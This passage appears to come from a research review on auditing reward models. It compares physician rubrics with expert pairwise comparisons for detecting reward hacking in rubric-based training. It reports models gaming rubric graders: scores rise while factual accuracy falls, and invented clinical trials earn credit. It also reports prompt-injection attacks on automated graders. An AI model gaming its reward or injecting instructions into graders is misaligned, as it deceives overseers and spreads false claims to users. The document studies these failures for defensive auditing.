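Both graders used the same physician-written rubrics, so the difference in scores came from the graders. An auditor using the cheaper grader would have reported steady progress while the answers got worse. Sonnet could also be wrong, but if it were merely too strict, its scores would have been lower throughout rather than turning downward. Sonnet cost 20 times as much, but that is a poor reason to leave it out of an audit, even if it is a reason not to use it at every training step.

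Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured the problem criterion by criterion. At regular intervals during training, they checked what share of the criteria for which a model had just begun to get credit were unanimously marked as not met by three stronger models. With GPT-4o mini as the training grader, this share rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions. With GPT-OSS-120B, a better grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

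The graders made three kinds of mistakes about equally often. They gave credit for a two-part criterion when the answer covered only one part, such as advice to stop a drug but not to see a doctor. They also credited claims that the answer only implied, and accepted claims that were related to the criterion but different. The better grader made the same kinds of mistakes less often. An auditor can reduce the risk from these mistakes by splitting compound criteria and having physicians check a sample of the "met" verdicts on the newest outputs.

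In both studies, the reward came from a language model applying a rubric, not from a reward model trained on human choices. The lesson probably applies to learned reward models too, since earlier research on them also found that true quality rose and then fell as training continued.

Mahmoud and colleagues also describe a way to decide when to pay for a new audit. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns the rubric's criteria. In their runs, the gap tracked the stronger graders' scores closely and stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the point where those scores peaked. This method needs no expert or outside grader, but it can't show what has gone wrong.

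### Exploits that nobody foresaw

Suppose a model learns during training that confidently describing an invented clinical trial raises its score. An expert who recognises that the trial is invented can vote against the answer, but a rubric penalises the invention only if one of its criteria covers it.

The better grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' study didn't solve this second problem. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, the three stronger models compared the trained model's answers with its answers from before training. They favoured the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but the untrained one on 78.4% when judging overall quality without a rubric. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, but factual correctness had fallen by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91.

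A likely explanation for the decline is that the rubrics mainly rewarded answers for including things. Mahmoud and colleagues found that 90.2% of the points were for content that should be present, and 8.6% were for being correct or leaving something out. After training, answers met more of the first kind of criterion (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the second, and they were longer and contained more false claims. The researchers note that this is only a correlation, and they did not test whether adding penalties would prevent the decline.

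HealthBench's rubrics also favor presence, with 76.1% of the weight on presence and 22.5% on absence. The answers to HealthBench questions also had better rubric scores but worse overall ratings. So physicians' rubrics that weren't used in the training still missed much of the damage.

No experts judged these answers, which limits what the result shows about comparisons by people. The three models agreed with human experts on single criteria about as well as experts agree with each other, but that is weak evidence that a physician would share their overall preference for the shorter, untrained answers. It seems believable that physicians would also prefer those answers, because few would want more false claims in exchange for completeness, but the rate at which they did so could be far from 78.4%.

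Experts also miss things. The hurried evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study accepted more wrong answers from the model after it was trained than before. A comparison is a good defence against an unforeseen exploit only if the expert has the time and sources to check the claims that decide the comparison.

Some exploits target the automated grader. *SoK* reports that attacks placing instructions to the grader in an answer succeeded 56.9% of the time on average against graders that used rubrics. A human expert would notice such an instruction. Automated comparisons also seem to offer some protection, since *SoK* cites evidence that they resist certain adversarial phrases better than absolute scoring does.

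*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) reports more favourable results for automated graders with rubrics. It found that long answers gained no advantage and that graders did not favour their own model's answers. GPT-5.6 Luna gave its own answers an average of 0.874 and Claude Sonnet 5's 0.886, while Sonnet gave Luna's answers 0.861 and its own 0.864. But the paper included only one model from each company, and a grader can be fair to answers from existing models and still be easy for a model in training to exploit. Training gives a model thousands of attempts to find whatever raises its score, so an audit needs outputs produced during training.

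### Locating the fault

Rubrics are better than expert comparisons at showing where a reward model goes wrong, though only for the qualities they list. With comparisons, the auditor must infer the fault from the experts' reasons, which may be incomplete or missing.

Mittal, Shar and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation*, developed a way to extract criteria from comparisons afterwards. They had a language model describe how the two pieces of code in each pair differed, combined these descriptions with criteria from human annotators, and scored every pair on every criterion. They then fitted two models of the form

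$$P(\text{first output wins}) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k \beta_k x_k\Big)$$

where $x_k$ is 1 if the first output does better on criterion $k$, −1 if the second does, and 0 if they are equal. One model predicts the developers' choices and the other predicts the automated judge's. A large gap between the two values of $\beta_k$ shows that the judge gives that criterion too much or too little weight.

If $\beta$ for correct totals were 1.5 for accountants and 0.2 for a reward model, and two spreadsheets differed only in whether their totals were correct, the accountants would choose the correct one 82% of the time and the reward model 55%. Mittal and colleagues found eight such gaps between developers and automated judges across three kinds of coding work. In chat, for example, the judges favoured longer explanations of code than the developers did.

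The regression's weak point is that a language model both generates the criteria and scores the pairs on them. The model can't generate a criterion for a difference it doesn't detect, so this analysis might also miss a subtle error that the reward model missed. The experts' written reasons are therefore worth collecting even if the auditor plans to use the regression.

### Independence from the training signal

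A rubric used as a reward can't also be used to audit that reward. If the rubric has no criterion about invented trials, training won't discourage them, and an audit with the same rubric won't count them. In the *Rubric Dropout* run, the model earned 98% of the points on its training rubrics late in training, while its HealthBench Hard score, as graded by Sonnet, averaged 28%. The two sets of questions differ in difficulty, so the gap itself means little, but anyone who saw only the 98% would have had no reason to look further.

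The paper's remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step, so that no single criterion is a constant target. With half the criteria left out, the HealthBench Hard score late in training was 30.1% instead of 28.2%, and the score on a science benchmark was 57.4% instead of 50.4%. The scores still fell from their peaks. Leaving out criteria makes a rubric harder to exploit but doesn't make it independent, since the model eventually trains on every criterion.

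An auditor could instead use new rubrics written by a language model, which would be cheap to produce in any quantity. Skalnes and colleagues tested how well such rubrics substitute for physicians' rubrics on 105 HealthBench conversations. They had GPT-5.6 Terra edit its replies to meet every criterion in a machine-written rubric, then graded the edited replies with the physicians' rubric. The edited replies met no more of the physicians' criteria than the originals when the rubrics came from the small model Qwen3.8-27B, and slightly more when the rubrics came from Claude Opus 5. But when the researchers had the replies edited to fail the machine-written criteria, the replies also failed many more of the physicians' criteria.

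A falling score on a machine-written rubric is a useful warning, but a rising score is poor evidence of improvement. Older ways of checking such rubrics did not show this difference and made all three rubric generators that Skalnes and colleagues tested look moderately good. The difference was found in one model's replies, which may already have been too good to improve much.

Comparisons, too, may not be independent of the reward model's training labels. If the same crowdworkers supply both the training labels and the audit comparisons, the auditor learns whether the reward model has learned their preferences, but not whether those preferences were sound. The experts in an audit should be different people from the labellers, and ideally should not use the labellers' written guidelines.

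### Which outputs to compare

GDPval's comparisons set a model's work against a human professional's, and an auditor might be tempted to reuse such pairs. They are a poor substitute for pairs of the trained model's own outputs, because training never asks the reward model to choose between a model and a person. In the method that both of the rubric-training studies used, the developer samples a group of outputs for each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average:

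$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{s}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of output $i$, $\mu$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores, and $A_i$ determines how strongly training makes output $i$ more or less likely. Only score differences within the group affect $A_i$.

Suppose a reward model adds 2 points to anything written by an AI, so that three outputs score 3.0, 2.5 and 2.0 instead of 1.0, 0.5 and 0. The mean also rises by 2 points, so training does not change. An audit that pairs AI outputs with human ones would still find a serious bias.

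The opposite error, always scoring human work higher, is more dangerous. A reward model that did this would match the experts in 61% of GPT-5's comparisons at launch, but it might be unable to tell a good GPT-5 spreadsheet from a bad one. Training with it would then be useless or harmful.

Pairs of the model's own outputs avoid this, but random pairs may contain few exploits. An auditor could pair an output that the reward model scored very highly with an average one for the same prompt, because training pushes the model towards high-scoring outputs. If experts prefer the average output about half the time, the top scores carry no information about quality. Pairs from before and after training instead show whether the training as a whole improved the work. Mahmoud and colleagues' judges favoured the untrained model in that kind of comparison.

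Close pairs are also more informative than easy ones, because most reward models would score high on an audit of easy pairs. This is why Lv and colleagues kept only the two best reports for each question.

### Evidence from using both

No published study appears to have audited the same reward model with both instruments on the same outputs, so advice about which to choose is an inference from similar studies.

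The legal study by Yang and colleagues comes closest, although each attorney used only one method per task, and different attorneys mostly saw different versions of the outputs. Comparisons recovered the intended order of quality much better than rubrics did, but the better outputs were usually also longer. The researchers therefore ran 300 more comparisons in which they reversed which output was longer. They estimate that about 66% of the above-chance preference for better work was associated with length. If this share applies to the whole study, removing it would lower the rate at which attorneys chose the better output from 66.9% to about 56%, close to the 54.2% for rubrics.

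The comparison isn't quite fair, because length may also have raised the rubric scores, and a thorough legal memo often has to be long. But it weakens the case that expert comparisons captured something about quality that rubrics missed.

In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), five experts judged the same paintings both by comparing pairs and by giving scores. The comparisons were more consistent between experts than the scores were in 14 of 15 groups. The advantage was largest for overall quality, where the scoring instructions were vaguest, which suggests that comparisons help most when the criteria are hard to define. However, scoring a painting on a scale is quite different from deciding whether a reply meets a specific medical criterion.

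#### Rubrics as a guide to comparisons

Huang and colleagues' legal benchmark combines rubrics with pairwise comparisons. People with legal training wrote a rubric for each task, and a language model or a set of rules scored answers from about 30 models against it. The researchers kept pairs with a score gap of at least 10%, and an annotator checked each pair against the rubric. This method costs less than paying experts to judge every possible pair, and it records why one answer should be preferred.

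The benchmark also tests reward models. The best single-score model picked the right answer 78.1% of the time, nearly 9 percentage points below Claude Opus 4.7, and others scored below 70%. So a reward model that does well on general preferences may still be a weak judge of legal work.

But the pairs that Huang and colleagues discarded would have included the ones an auditor most needs, in which the rubric missed something important. An audit should keep the discarded pairs and have a second expert review them. The winning answers are also a third longer on average, so a reward model could do better than chance by favouring longer answers.

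A rubric can also make a judge less accurate. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, tested a reward model on 300 difficult pairs. It was right 61.0% of the time without a rubric, 74.7% with a good rubric and 49.3% with a bad one. Part of this gap arises because GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly on how well they separated the right answer from the wrong one. Still, the fall below 61.0% shows that a bad rubric can lead a reward model to choose the wrong answer.

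Human experts might do the same. A simple precaution is to have them choose before they see the rubric, then mark its criteria. When an expert's choice conflicts with the rubric score, the expert explains why, and the explanation may reveal a criterion missing from the rubric. *SoK* notes that nobody has yet tested comparisons in which judges give a reason for each criterion, so it is unclear how much time this would add.

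#### Comparisons as a source of rubrics

The reverse approach is to learn rubrics from experts' choices. Lv and colleagues trained a model to write a rubric for each research question. Part of its reward was +1 if the rubric scored the report experts preferred above the one they rejected, and −1 if not. On pairs outside the training data, its rubrics separated preferred from rejected reports better than generic rubrics or those from a model without this training.

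Deriving rubrics from comparisons would let an auditor pay for the comparisons once and then score later outputs with the rubrics, which addresses the main weakness of comparisons. But the rubrics can only reflect differences that appeared in the original pairs, so the auditor would still need new comparisons for a new exploit. Lv and colleagues also used the rubrics as rewards to train research systems, and a developer who does that needs other judgments for the audit.

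The rubrics may not have to be long. Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) found in *CDRRM* that deleting a few criteria from each machine-written rubric in an existing dataset changed a reward model's accuracy by at most 0.42 points. Chen and colleagues' method first identifies which differences between the two responses matter, and their reward model then writes criteria only for those. Experts in an audit could do the same in a few lines, for example by noting that one spreadsheet has a wrong total and a nicer layout, and that only the total affected their choice. Both papers tested their methods on general benchmarks, without specialists, so the benefit for professional work is a guess.

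*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed in which researchers plant known biases in an automated judge and observe how a model exploits them during training. To compare the two audits directly, researchers could plant a bias in a reward model the same way, for example by making it give extra points for citing a trial whether or not the trial exists. One group of physicians would then audit the reward model with rubrics and another with comparisons, with the same number of paid hours and no hint of what to look for. Repeating this with several biases, some covered by the rubrics and some not, would show which audit finds more of them for the money.
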